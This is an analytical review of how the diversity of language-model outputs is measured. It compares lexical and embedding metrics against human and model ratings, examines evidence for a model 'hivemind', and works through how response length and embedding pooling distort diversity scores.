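The two halves of the table are not on the same scale. The content label has only two values, so even a metric that scored every high-diversity set above every low-diversity set would reach a $\rho$ of only about 0.87. The raters' 0.85 on stories is therefore close to the maximum. With the best cut-off, their ratings classified 95 per cent of the story sets correctly, and 81 to 89 per cent of the sets on the other two tasks. Distinct-n classified 67 to 77 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

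Distinct-n correlates with temperature at least as strongly as any other measure, including human ratings, but it ranks at or near the bottom on content. The strong correlation with temperature is unsurprising, because temperature affects the choice of each token and distinct-n counts distinct sequences of tokens. Tevet and Berant's examples include endings to a story about a neighbour's house fire. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings are "It was a fire." At 1.1, one of them is "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The higher-temperature endings contain many more distinct word sequences, but a reader learns little more from them about what happened. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of the text. A rise in a metric's scores with temperature therefore shows only that the metric responds to randomness in word choice.

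Wording also affects the content test. People who write five different answers tend to use different words, so distinct-n does better than chance. Tevet and Berant therefore released a larger dataset, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets, and selected roughly half of them so that distinct-n has no correlation with the content label. All the embedding metrics did worse on this subset. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) lists the correlations for Sentence-BERT, which fall from 0.80 to 0.73 on prompts, from 0.68 to 0.53 on replies and from 0.75 to 0.63 on stories. Some of Sentence-BERT's success on the full dataset therefore came from differences in wording.

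Human ratings also have weaknesses. In a pilot, Tevet and Berant found that people gave varied sets low diversity ratings if the responses were poor, so in the final instructions they told workers to ignore quality. People also struggled to rate sets of more than ten responses. When workers rated only the variety of form, their ratings for replies still correlated at 0.56 with the content label, which suggests that people don't fully separate form from content.

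### Fluent sentences and scrambled ones

Poor text is a particular concern with base models. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) deliberately varied text quality. In their main task, a model must write plausible sentences that contain given words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". Three language models wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others. They made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense, shuffling the nouns, or shuffling all the words in each sentence.

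They then compared 12 metrics with ratings from GPT-4o, which scored each set five times on a scale of 1 to 5. The lexical metrics agreed well with GPT-4o's ratings on fluent sets but often failed on low-quality ones, giving high scores even to scrambled sentences. The embedding metrics were reliable on both.

Lexical metrics can also misjudge the diversity of fluent text. In one of the paper's examples, four sentences say in slightly different ways that a couple walks the dog in the park, two with "every morning" and two with "every evening". Reversed self-BLEU gives this set 0.593, but only 0.486 to another set in which one couple leaves the dog at home. A Vendi Score computed from embeddings reverses the order, giving the first set 1.92 and the second 2.69.

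The weak point of the study is its labels, which came from GPT-4o. Five trained annotators compared 70 pairs of sets and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6 per cent of the time on average, but all 70 pairs came from the fluent sets. The difference between lexical and embedding metrics was found on the low-quality sets, where the labels depend on a prompt that told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. Most users would agree with that rule, but it builds part of the result into the labels used to judge the metrics. GPT-4o was also a poor judge in a simpler format. When asked to choose the more diverse of two sets, it picked the second in 87.0 per cent of pairs, even though the researchers had randomly swapped the order.

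Base models rarely produce fully scrambled sentences, so the test exaggerates the problem. But if a base model writes more incoherent text than its aligned version, a lexical metric will probably count some of that incoherence as diversity.

### Predicting one response from the others

Khoriaty and colleagues use neither word counts nor embeddings. They show a base model the responses one after another and measure how well it predicts each new one. Let $\theta$ be the scoring model, $p$ the prompt and $\lVert r_k \rVert$ the length of response $k$ in bytes. The *conditional surprise* of response $k$, in bits per byte, is

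$$a_k = -\frac{1}{\lVert r_k \rVert} \log_2 \theta(r_k \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

If the responses resemble one another, the scoring model learns the pattern and $a_k$ falls. The last value, $a_n$, is the surprise that remains after the model has read all the other responses. The researchers average it over many random orders. Random characters would get the highest value of all, so they multiply by a coherence factor $C$, which is high when the scoring model finds each response plausible by itself:

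$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the surprise of response $i$, in bits per byte, when the model has seen only the prompt. They tested the formula on artificial sets of ten responses, with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model.

| Type of set | $a_n$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one answer | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
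| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of text, words scrambled | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent text together | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The coherence factor prevents random characters from scoring high. Varied coherent text scores about twice as high as paraphrases, but both kinds of set that contain incoherent text score even higher. The mixed set scores highest, and a base model that sometimes answers well and sometimes rambles would produce a similar set.

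A second test varied the number of *modes*, or kinds of response. From a pool of 50 formats, including haiku, recipes, computer code and legal disclaimers, Khoriaty and colleagues assembled sets of 20 short pieces about rain that used between one and ten formats. The final surprise, measured here in total bits per response, rose at every step:

| Formats in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
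| Final surprise (bits) | 9.3 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 48.0 | 66.9 | 77.8 |

This is good evidence that $a_n$ rises with the number of kinds of text in a set. But the kinds differ mainly in format, so the test can't show whether $a_n$ would also rise for a set of five different opinions written in similar paragraphs.

McDiv comes closer to testing that. The table gives the percentage of sets that each metric sorts correctly with its best cut-off.

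| Metric | All of McDiv: prompts | Replies | Stories | Subset with form neutralised: prompts | Replies | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional surprise ($D$) | 85 | 72 | 72 | 79 | 65 | 63 |
| Sentence-BERT | 90 | 83 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 80 |
| Distinct-n | 75 | 74 | 74 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Conditional surprise does worse than Sentence-BERT everywhere, and on the full dataset it beats distinct-n on only one of three tasks. It clearly beats distinct-n on the subset, partly because Tevet and Berant chose those sets to make distinct-n useless. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that they settled on their formula after seeing the benchmark results, so these figures may overstate how well it performs. In a preliminary comparison, a larger scoring model did slightly worse on nearly every content task.

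They also found a flaw in McDiv. The workers chose which of their own responses to paraphrase and tended to pick specific or dramatic ones, such as "He scored winner" for a story about a basketball game. In the story subset, the first response takes 1.15 bits per byte to encode under the scoring model in low-diversity sets and 0.98 in high-diversity sets. No other responses are in the model's context at that point, so diversity cannot explain the gap. The two groups therefore differ in the kind of content as well as in its variety, and a metric could do better or worse on McDiv for that reason.

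Khoriaty and colleagues then scored OLMo 2 7B at four stages of training. They sampled ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, truncated the responses to each prompt to the same number of bytes, and dropped prompts whose truncated responses were shorter than 50 bytes. They kept 150 prompts from the AlpacaFarm evaluation set and 39 from NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark.

| Stage | AlpacaFarm prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
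|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity correlated positively with these scores across prompts. The paper presents the experiment as validation of the metric, but this assumes that the responses really did become less diverse, which is what such metrics are supposed to test. No one rated these responses, and three metrics can agree because they all respond to the same change in wording or layout. McDiv and the commonsense study don't settle this, because neither asked people to compare a base model's responses with those of its aligned version.

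### What a cosine of 0.8 means

A metric can rank response sets correctly and still produce values that are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.8 is evidence of repetition only if responses without repetition would normally score lower. Researchers therefore need a *null distribution*, the range of scores they would expect if the effect they claim were absent.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) quotes and re-examines its main results, and the choice of null distribution is central to the dispute. In the best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that the responses "form just two primary clusters", one comparing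 time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Their broader evidence comes from prompts that real users wrote. In 79 per cent of the response pools, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while responses to different prompts had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. The repetition persisted when they used min-p, a sampling method whose inventors claim it increases diversity. They describe the pattern as a long-term risk to human creativity and conclude that developers need to address it in training.

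Jiang and colleagues gave the auditors responses from 43 of their models. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues also found a median cosine of about 0.11 for responses to different prompts, with only 0.05 per cent of such pairs exceeding 0.8. But such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two people or models answering the same prompt would produce more similar texts than that if they stayed on topic.

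For a stricter comparison, the auditors used pairs of responses that answer the same prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and paired responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 responses to each prompt and assigned every response to one idea, without using embeddings.

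| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (model's labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, with min-p (original paper) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Using the clusters as a standard is slightly circular, because they come from the same embeddings as the similarities. The model's labels avoid this problem and give nearly the same median. Neither method determines how finely to divide ideas. Dividing them too finely raises the median, because some pairs that share an idea then count as different.

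The typical similarity between pairs of responses with different ideas also varied widely between prompts, from 0.26 to 0.90 under the clustering method. It was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts, so no single threshold can work for all of them. A pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine similarity than a pair that does not about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Cosine similarity therefore contains information about whether responses share an idea, but much less than a fixed threshold implies.

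An effect does survive the stricter comparison. Pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. A rough calculation gives a sense of what this means. Suppose that a share $s$ of all pairs express the same idea, that every one of those pairs exceeds 0.8, and that the other pairs exceed it 20 per cent of the time. Then

$$s + 0.20\,(1 - s) = 0.612, \qquad s \approx 0.51$$

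With 32 per cent instead of 20, $s$ is about 0.43. The true share would have to be higher, because some pairs with the same idea will fall below 0.8. If the audit's rates apply to the pairs in the original paper, roughly half of those pairs express the same idea. A model that gave one idea 70 per cent of the time and never repeated any other would produce about that much overlap, since $0.7^2$ is 0.49. That is a lot of repetition, although people answering the same prompts would also repeat one another to some extent.

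### Time as a river

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the well-known metaphor example. They collected 750 responses to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 mostly newer models and used Claude Fable 5 to record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of responses and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. These shares can overlap because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1 per cent compared time to a river.

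In the 2,150 responses that the original researchers supplied, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2 per cent, and only 3.3 per cent used weaving. The audit therefore contradicts the description of two clusters, but one dominant metaphor with many rare ones is if anything less varied than two equal clusters would be. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute the concentration.

A model rather than people assigned these labels, but readers can easily check them. A separate instance of the same model relabelled 100 responses from each collection without seeing the earlier labels. Its main label matched one of the response's original labels in all 100 cases from the newer collection and 96 from the older one. Responses about time are also unusually uniform. In a separate labelling of 100 responses per topic, done twice, the most common idea covered an average of 68 per cent of responses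 about time and 23 per cent of those about nature.

An average cosine similarity cannot reveal this kind of pattern. The audit's own responses had an average similarity of 0.805 within single models, which agrees with the original report. Either one dominant metaphor with a few exceptions or many mild rephrasings could produce that average.

Embedding scores can also rise without a clear increase in ideas. With a prompt to write as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank within models, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of labelled ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the responses that the labeller could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The count of ideas is also uncertain, because the labeller could not classify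 20 per cent of responses to the ordinary prompt, and this share roughly doubled under the strongest rewordings.

The audit cannot show whether models repeat themselves more than people do, because neither team has a matched set of human responses. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a pool of models that uses this metaphor much more than other metaphors might be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human responses to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, and they leave open whether it exists.

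### A house style can look like a loss of ideas

The median of 0.70 for different ideas comes from model-written responses, so it includes any style those models share, such as similar register, length or stock phrases. Style alone adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Style could add more when two responses share a topic, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not measure that without human responses.

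Style could account for part of the gap in scores between base and aligned models. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of the response pairs from each model express the same idea, and that these pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.85. The base model writes in many registers, and its pairs with different ideas have a similarity of 0.55. The aligned model always writes in the same helpful tone, which raises that figure to 0.70. The average similarity is then 0.64 for the base model and 0.745 for the aligned one. The average cosine distance is therefore 29 per cent lower for the aligned model (0.255 compared with 0.36), although the two models repeat ideas equally often.

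Responses that wander off the topic distort the comparison in the same direction. Sixteen responses that all address the question with different ideas might have an average similarity of 0.70, and so an average distance of 0.30. If two of them were instead about unrelated subjects, 29 of the 120 pairs would drop to a similarity of about 0.11, and the average distance would rise to 0.44. The diversity score would be nearly 50 per cent higher, although the set would contain two fewer useful responses. A base model that sometimes continues a question with more questions can get a higher diversity score in this way.

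The effect of style would show if each model's average score were calculated using only pairs with different ideas. In the invented example, that average would be 0.55 for one model and 0.70 for the other, although 30 per cent of each model's pairs would repeat an idea.

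## How response length changes the scores

Kirk and colleagues' warning about long RLHF outputs concerns a *length confound*, a difference in diversity scores that arises because one model writes longer responses. Separating it from a real loss of variety requires understanding how length enters each formula and running tests that change as little as possible apart from length.

### Why longer text repeats more words

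In distinct-1, every additional token increases the total, $C$, by one, but it increases the number of different tokens, $N$, only if it has not appeared before. Let $q_c$ be the probability that the $c$-th token is new. The expected value of distinct-1 is then the average of these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{C}\right] = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c$$

The first token is always new, so $q_1 = 1$. If each token $w$ has a fixed probability $p_w$ and the draws are independent, then

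$$q_c = \sum_w p_w (1 - p_w)^{c-1}$$

This shrinks as $c$ grows, so each new term is below the average of the earlier ones and lowers the average. Distinct-1 therefore falls with length even if the writer keeps choosing words in the same way. Scores for longer sequences also fall, but more slowly, because longer sequences repeat less often.

Psycholinguists ran into this problem long before language models existed. Liu and colleagues trace the metric to studies of children with communication disorders, in which a child's score dropped as the child said more.

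In sets of 2,000 sentences, with every sentence in a set the same length, Distinct-1 fell sharply as length increased, while EAD stayed roughly level. Both patterns held for film and television subtitles and for text from a program that drew tokens from a fixed artificial distribution.

### What EAD corrects in a set of sixteen

The artificial test is easier for EAD than it seems. The test's formula averages Poisson distributions over every mean from 0 to the vocabulary size $V$. The integral gives nearly all tokens a probability of almost exactly $1/V$, which is the assumption built into EAD. The level curve therefore confirms the algebra but is little evidence about real language.

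The subtitles are a better test, but 2,000 sentences contain many more tokens than a typical response set. With $V = 30{,}522$, EAD multiplies distinct-1 by 1.01 for 16 responses of 40 tokens and by 1.08 for 16 responses of 300 tokens. It therefore raises the longer set's score by only about 7 per cent relative to the shorter set's.

Real vocabulary growth slows far more than that. We can estimate it roughly with Zipf's law, which gives the $r$-th most common word a probability proportional to $1/r$. The expected number of different words in $C$ independent draws is $\sum_r \left(1 - (1-p_r)^C\right)$. The table gives calculated values for single words, not measurements.

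| Set | Total tokens | Distinct-1 | Scaling factor | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 responses of 40 tokens | 640 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| 16 responses of 300 tokens | 4,800 | 0.43 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 sentences of 10 tokens | 20,000 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 sentences of 40 tokens | 80,000 | 0.18 | 2.83 | 0.51 |

For the response sets, distinct-1 falls by 30 per cent and EAD by 25 per cent, so EAD removes only a small part of the length effect. For the large sets, EAD overcorrects and rises with length. The subtitle curves stayed level, presumably because real text repeats itself more than independent draws do. Those curves come from a scale at which the correction is large, so they don't show that EAD works for sixteen responses.

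A larger vocabulary makes the correction even smaller. With $V = 100{,}000$, the scaling factor for 4,800 tokens is 1.02. Averaging scores over sequences of one to five tokens, as Karouzos and colleagues do, reduces the length effect because five-token sequences seldom repeat, so their scores stay close to the maximum at any length.

Liu and colleagues also compared both metrics with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On subtitles, it was 0.62 for distinct-1 and 0.65 for EAD. The systems' average responses were all between 8 and 12 tokens long, so the comparison barely tested large differences in length. The published EAD scores were two to three times as high as the distinct-1 scores, and both seem to have been calculated over thousands of responses per system, whereas people rated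 samples of 15. Raters were also told not to count distinct words, because new ones are harder to add to a longer sentence, which is much the same principle that EAD follows.

EAD still declined with length on Twitter data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the character limit makes users pack more information into few words. They advise researchers to plot EAD against length on the training data before relying on the metric.

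### Other lexical scores on news articles

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* scored 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, both in full and cut to their first three sentences. Because the two versions of an article have the same author and subject, comparing them gives a rough test of how length affects the other lexical scores.

| Score | First three sentences (76 words on average) | Whole article (452 words) | Sign of lower diversity |
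|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 2.37 | 2.62 | Higher |
| Compression ratio, part-of-speech tags | 5.50 | 5.54 | Higher |
| N-gram diversity | 3.04 | 2.64 | Lower |
| Moving-average type-token ratio | 0.856 | 0.837 | Lower |
| Self-repetition | 4.28 | 6.22 | Higher |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.003 | Higher |

The whole articles score as less diverse on every measure in the table, although self-BLEU barely changes. Self-repetition changes the most because a longer text contains more four-word sequences that can match. Journalists also put the most specific information at the top, so some of the difference could come from content rather than length.

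Across all the sources in the study, length correlated highly with scores based on the ratio of different words to total words, moderately with scores based on pairwise similarity, and only weakly with self-BLEU. Jaccard similarity probably rises somewhat with length. Under the Zipf calculation, two independent texts have a Jaccard similarity of 0.07 at 40 tokens and 0.10 at 300, because common words turn up in both.

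### Why averaging draws embeddings together

Many embedding models produce a vector for a whole text by averaging the vectors of its tokens, a step called *pooling*. A toy model shows how this can affect the scores. Suppose a response consists of $m$ pieces, such as sentences, each with a unit vector, and its embedding is the average of those vectors. Let $s$ be the cosine between the vectors of two pieces of the same response, and $\rho$ the cosine between those of pieces from different responses.

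Averaging leaves the dot product of two responses at $\rho$. But the average vector is shorter than its pieces, because their differences partly cancel. Its squared length is $s + (1-s)/m$. The cosine divides by the vectors' lengths, and so

$$\cos(y_i, y_j) = \frac{\rho}{s + \frac{1-s}{m}}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the result depends heavily on what the extra pieces contain. The last column gives the Vendi score for 16 responses, calculated with the formula for equal similarities.

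| Pieces per response | Cosine: one piece repeated ($s = 1$) | Cosine: one theme ($s = 0.6$) | Cosine: free mixture ($s = 0.2$) | Vendi Score: free mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 2.4 |

In the free mixture, the pieces are equally varied in every row, but the Vendi Score falls from 13.4 to 2.4 as responses get longer. Part of this fall reflects real similarity, since two long answers that contain most of the same content are alike overall. But the lower score doesn't imply that the model can produce a smaller range of content.

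### Cutting the same comments to different lengths

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, tested the effect on real text. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. At every length they computed the average cosine similarity between comments with three embedding models. Two of these, BGE and mpnet, were trained to compare sentences, and the third, DeBERTa, is a general language model without that training.

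| Embedding model | Similarity at 10 words | Similarity at 150 words | Change in cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 | −67% |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | −29% |
| mpnet | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths | At most 3%, with no steady trend |

With DeBERTa, the apparent diversity falls by two thirds as the same comments get longer. The fall is smaller with BGE, but still large enough to matter. For comparison, cosine distance fell by about 62 per cent from the base version of Olmo 3 to the reasoning version. That comparison used responses to the same prompt, so the figures cannot be subtracted from each other, but length effects can be about as large as the differences researchers want to explain.

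Liu and Shu re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservative users of one Reddit forum began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. The reported rise in similarity was 0.0081, while truncation alone changed DeBERTa's scores by eight times as much. Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. DeBERTa similarity also fell until 2022 and then levelled off. In an analysis that extended the early decline past 2022, this levelling off therefore appeared as a rise.

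They confirmed this with a *length-only placebo*. They replaced each comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month, which removed differences in topic, politics and period but kept the lengths similar. The original difference between conservative and liberal users was 0.0089. The placebo difference averaged 0.0072 over fifty repetitions, or 81 per cent of the original.

Short comments could still differ from long ones in content, so Liu and Shu ran a stricter simulation. They took comments from a single pool of 8,000 and shortened them to the lengths observed in each group and month. This reproduced 78 per cent of the difference with DeBERTa and 96 per cent with BGE. With mpnet, the simulated and observed differences were practically equal, at 0.0032 and 0.0031. An embedding model that looks almost unaffected by length can therefore still produce a small difference that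 is due entirely to length.

The direction of the length effect also depends on the embedding model. On answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, hardly changed under BGE, and fell under mpnet up to about 40 words. On two technical sites, DeBERTa similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, while the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The placebo produced larger increases, of 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, and almost nothing remained of the original increase after Liu and Shu removed the placebo's contribution.

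### Length or change of topic

Cutting a comment from 150 words to 10 also removes most of its content, so the truncation test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of how many topics a text covers. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the fundamental causes are pooling and changes of topic within a text, not length.

Researchers lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in three ways: repeating each sentence, joining it to the sentences that followed, and joining it to random sentences from the same source. They then embedded the results with a large version of BGE and computed the average distance between texts.

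Repetition corresponds to $s = 1$ in the toy model, and random joining corresponds to the free mixture. On the abstracts, tenfold repetition reduced the average distance only slightly. Joining ten random sentences reduced it about three times as much, and joining consecutive sentences had an effect in between. Adding length without new content therefore reduced the distance somewhat, which the toy model doesn't predict, but adding topics reduced it much more.

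Embedding models process a text as a whole, so averaging separate sentence vectors only approximates their output. Gao and colleagues tested this by embedding groups of ten sentences both separately and as one text. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further the whole text's vector was from the sentences' separate vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Their main theorem on pooling is less useful for estimating the size of the effect. They prove that pooling reduces the average distance between $n$ texts, but in the theorem's basic form, which uses dot products, the reduction is at most $(1-S)/n$, where $S$ is the average similarity. For 1,000 texts with $S = 0.2$, that is 0.0008. The large effect comes from the shortening of the average vectors, which they discuss only briefly at the end of the proof.

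If topic changes matter this much, pooling can affect responses of equal length differently, so matching the two models on length would not remove this difference. In the invented answers about sleep, each aligned response covers four topics. A base response of the same length that discussed only coffee would lose less of its distinctiveness to pooling.

In *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, Foland (2025) reports no strong length signal in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model for sentences and paragraphs. He had a language model write 490 paragraphs and eight paraphrases of each, some concise and some wordy. He then correlated each dimension of the embeddings with the paraphrase's length relative to the original. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and none exceeded 0.45. Foland concluded that length alone was unlikely to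 change the cosine similarity between embeddings much.

The result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. With 4,410 texts, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.015, or about 0.045 if only the 490 paragraphs count as independent. A spread of 0.2 suggests that many dimensions carry some length information, and the cosine adds them up. Paraphrases also keep the content fixed, much like Gao and colleagues' repeated sentences, so the test leaves out the change of topic that usually comes with a change in length. It also didn't measure whether unrelated texts become more similar as they get longer. The result is consistent with a small effect for this model, as with mpnet, but not with the assumption that sentence embedding models in general are safe from length effects.

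### Cutting responses to the same length

Whether a study should remove the effect of length depends on the claim it is testing. Truncation is the simplest way to remove it. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest. This lowered the compression ratio of whole articles from 2.62 to 2.27, which, as expected, matched the ratio for their first three sentences.

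Truncation also changed which models looked repetitive. On CNN/DailyMail, StableLM wrote the longest summaries, at 133 words, and had the highest compression ratio, at 2.72. After truncation, its ratio fell to 2.39, while Llama-2's rose from 2.54 to 2.96, the highest of all. The rise is surprising because shorter text normally contains less repetition, but stock openings repeated across summaries would explain it.

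Stock openings are common in other tasks too. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) examined 20,000 short stories by Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B. The most repetitive pattern was a preposition followed by an article, as in "In the" or "As a". It appeared in 15,782 stories, and 23 per cent of its occurrences were at the start of a story. Truncation keeps these openings and discards the later text, where the stories might diverge. If an aligned model tends to begin with the same sentence, its diversity score after truncation could be much too low.

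Truncation can also make answers look more diverse than they are. The shortest base answer about sleep, "Stop drinking coffee after lunch," has five words. When the aligned answers are cut to five words, they mention a fixed wake-up time, afternoon caffeine or a dark bedroom, and one contains no advice yet. They seem to differ in content, although the complete answers all give the same advice in different orders.

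Adding one model with shorter outputs also means cutting and scoring every other model's outputs again, which is impossible if nobody has kept them. A single very short response can force all the others to be cut to a few words. Dropping prompts with such short responses, as Khoriaty and colleagues did, changes which prompts count toward the scores.

### Asking for a length, or matching on it

Asking models for a fixed number of words avoids cutting sentences in half, but the lengths still vary. Deshpande and colleagues asked models to rewrite their own stories in exactly the same number of words. The lengths of the two versions differed by only 0.7 words on average, but the standard deviation was 11.3 and few pairs matched exactly. Base models are less likely to follow such an instruction, and limiting the number of tokens they can generate just truncates their responses. The request can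 also change what an aligned model writes, because a model with room for only 40 words has to leave points out.

Matching compares only responses of similar length and leaves their text unchanged. Deshpande and colleagues used it to choose DPO training pairs in which the preferred story was both more diverse and better than the rejected one. They required the two stories to be within five words of each other in length. A comparison method without this rule chose preferred stories that were 49.9 words shorter on average. For selection, they measured diversity by entropy, here a measure of how unpredictable a story is to the model, which favoured short texts. Without the length rule, training for diversity would therefore also have trained the model to write shorter stories.

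When the two models rarely write at the same length, a comparison of length-matched answers doesn't describe either model's normal behaviour. If most base answers have fewer than 80 words and most aligned answers have more than 200, the matched sample contains unusually short aligned answers and unusually long base answers, which might be the ones that ramble.

*Stratification* is a coarser kind of matching. Liu and Shu divided comments into five length groups, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed the average similarity within each group, and averaged the five results. With DeBERTa, this reduced the difference between conservative and liberal users from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. They required at least five comments in every group, so at least 25 in total. Sixteen responses are too few for this, so a study of response sets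 would need more samples or fewer groups.

### Adjusting the scores by regression or centring

Regression uses all the responses. The researcher models the diversity score as a function of length and model, then estimates the difference between models at equal length. In Liu and Shu's data, adding average word count to the analysis cut the difference between the two groups from 0.0089 to 0.0024. They call this the crudest control. A straight line fits poorly if similarity levels off or reverses as length increases, as it can with embeddings. If the two models' lengths do not overlap, the estimate also depends on an extrapolation that the researcher has no data to check.

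*Centring* is meant to remove the common direction that pooling strengthens. The researcher subtracts the average vector of the whole collection from every embedding, then usually rescales the resulting vectors to length 1. After centring, DeBERTa similarity in the truncation test followed a U-shape instead of rising steadily with length. It fell from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40, then climbed back to 0.321 at 150. The shortest and the longest comments form two separate groups, both far from the average.

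Centring can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu re-analysed 293 stories from an experiment in which some writers received an idea from an AI system. Under all three embedding models, the assisted stories were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more alike than the unassisted ones. After centring and rescaling, they appeared 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations less alike. The assisted stories lay close to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified their small differences. Uniform responses from an aligned model could look diverse for the same reason if they lay closer to the pooled average than the base model's responses.

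Liu and Shu recommend measures that do not rescale, such as each text's squared distance from its own group's average, which recovered the effect in the stories. This measure avoids the damage from centring, but length still affects it, so they recommend computing it within groups of texts of similar length.

The length-only placebo could be adapted to check comparisons between base and aligned models. The replacement responses would have to answer the same prompt, because otherwise the placebo would also remove the shared topic. They would also have to come from both models. If only the aligned model writes 300-word answers, every replacement for a 300-word answer comes from that model, and the placebo reproduces any real loss of diversity along with the effect of length.

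### Ranking a text against others of its length

Deshpande and colleagues proposed *Diversity Decile* to compare texts of different lengths without cutting or discarding them. They collected 800,000 stories from Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B, grouped them by word count, and recorded the nine cutoff scores that divide each group into ten equal parts. A new story gets a number from 0 to 9 according to where its score falls among stories of the same length.

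Suppose, as an invented example, that a 60-word story has a distinct-1 score of 0.80, and a 140-word story has one of 0.68. The shorter story looks more diverse. But if 0.80 is an average score for 60 words, and 0.68 is in the top fifth for 140 words, the deciles reverse the order. To compare two models, the researchers subtract one model's average decile from the other's:

$$\Delta DD = \overline{DD}_{\text{tuned}} - \overline{DD}_{\text{starting}}$$

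They applied this to stories by OLMo 2 7B before and after training on 3,000 length-matched pairs. The trained model's average decile rose on every lexical diversity score except the Maas index, where it fell slightly. The gains were larger overall than without length matching. The quality score, from a separate reward model, fell slightly relative to stories of the same length.

The adjustment matters here because the model wrote longer stories after training, even though its training pairs had matching lengths. Another of the paper's scores, *divergent semantic integration* (DSI), averages the distances between the words' embeddings within one story and tends to be higher for longer texts. DSI rose from 0.850 to 0.856, and some of that rise may be due to length.

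Human judgements give some support to the gains. Four annotators compared pairs of stories and judged the length-matched model's more diverse than the starting model's in 50 to 72 per cent of cases, and some of the rest were ties. Two of the four were involved in the study, and the researchers had selected pairs with few words in common. The instructions didn't mention length, so the annotators may also have favoured the longer stories.

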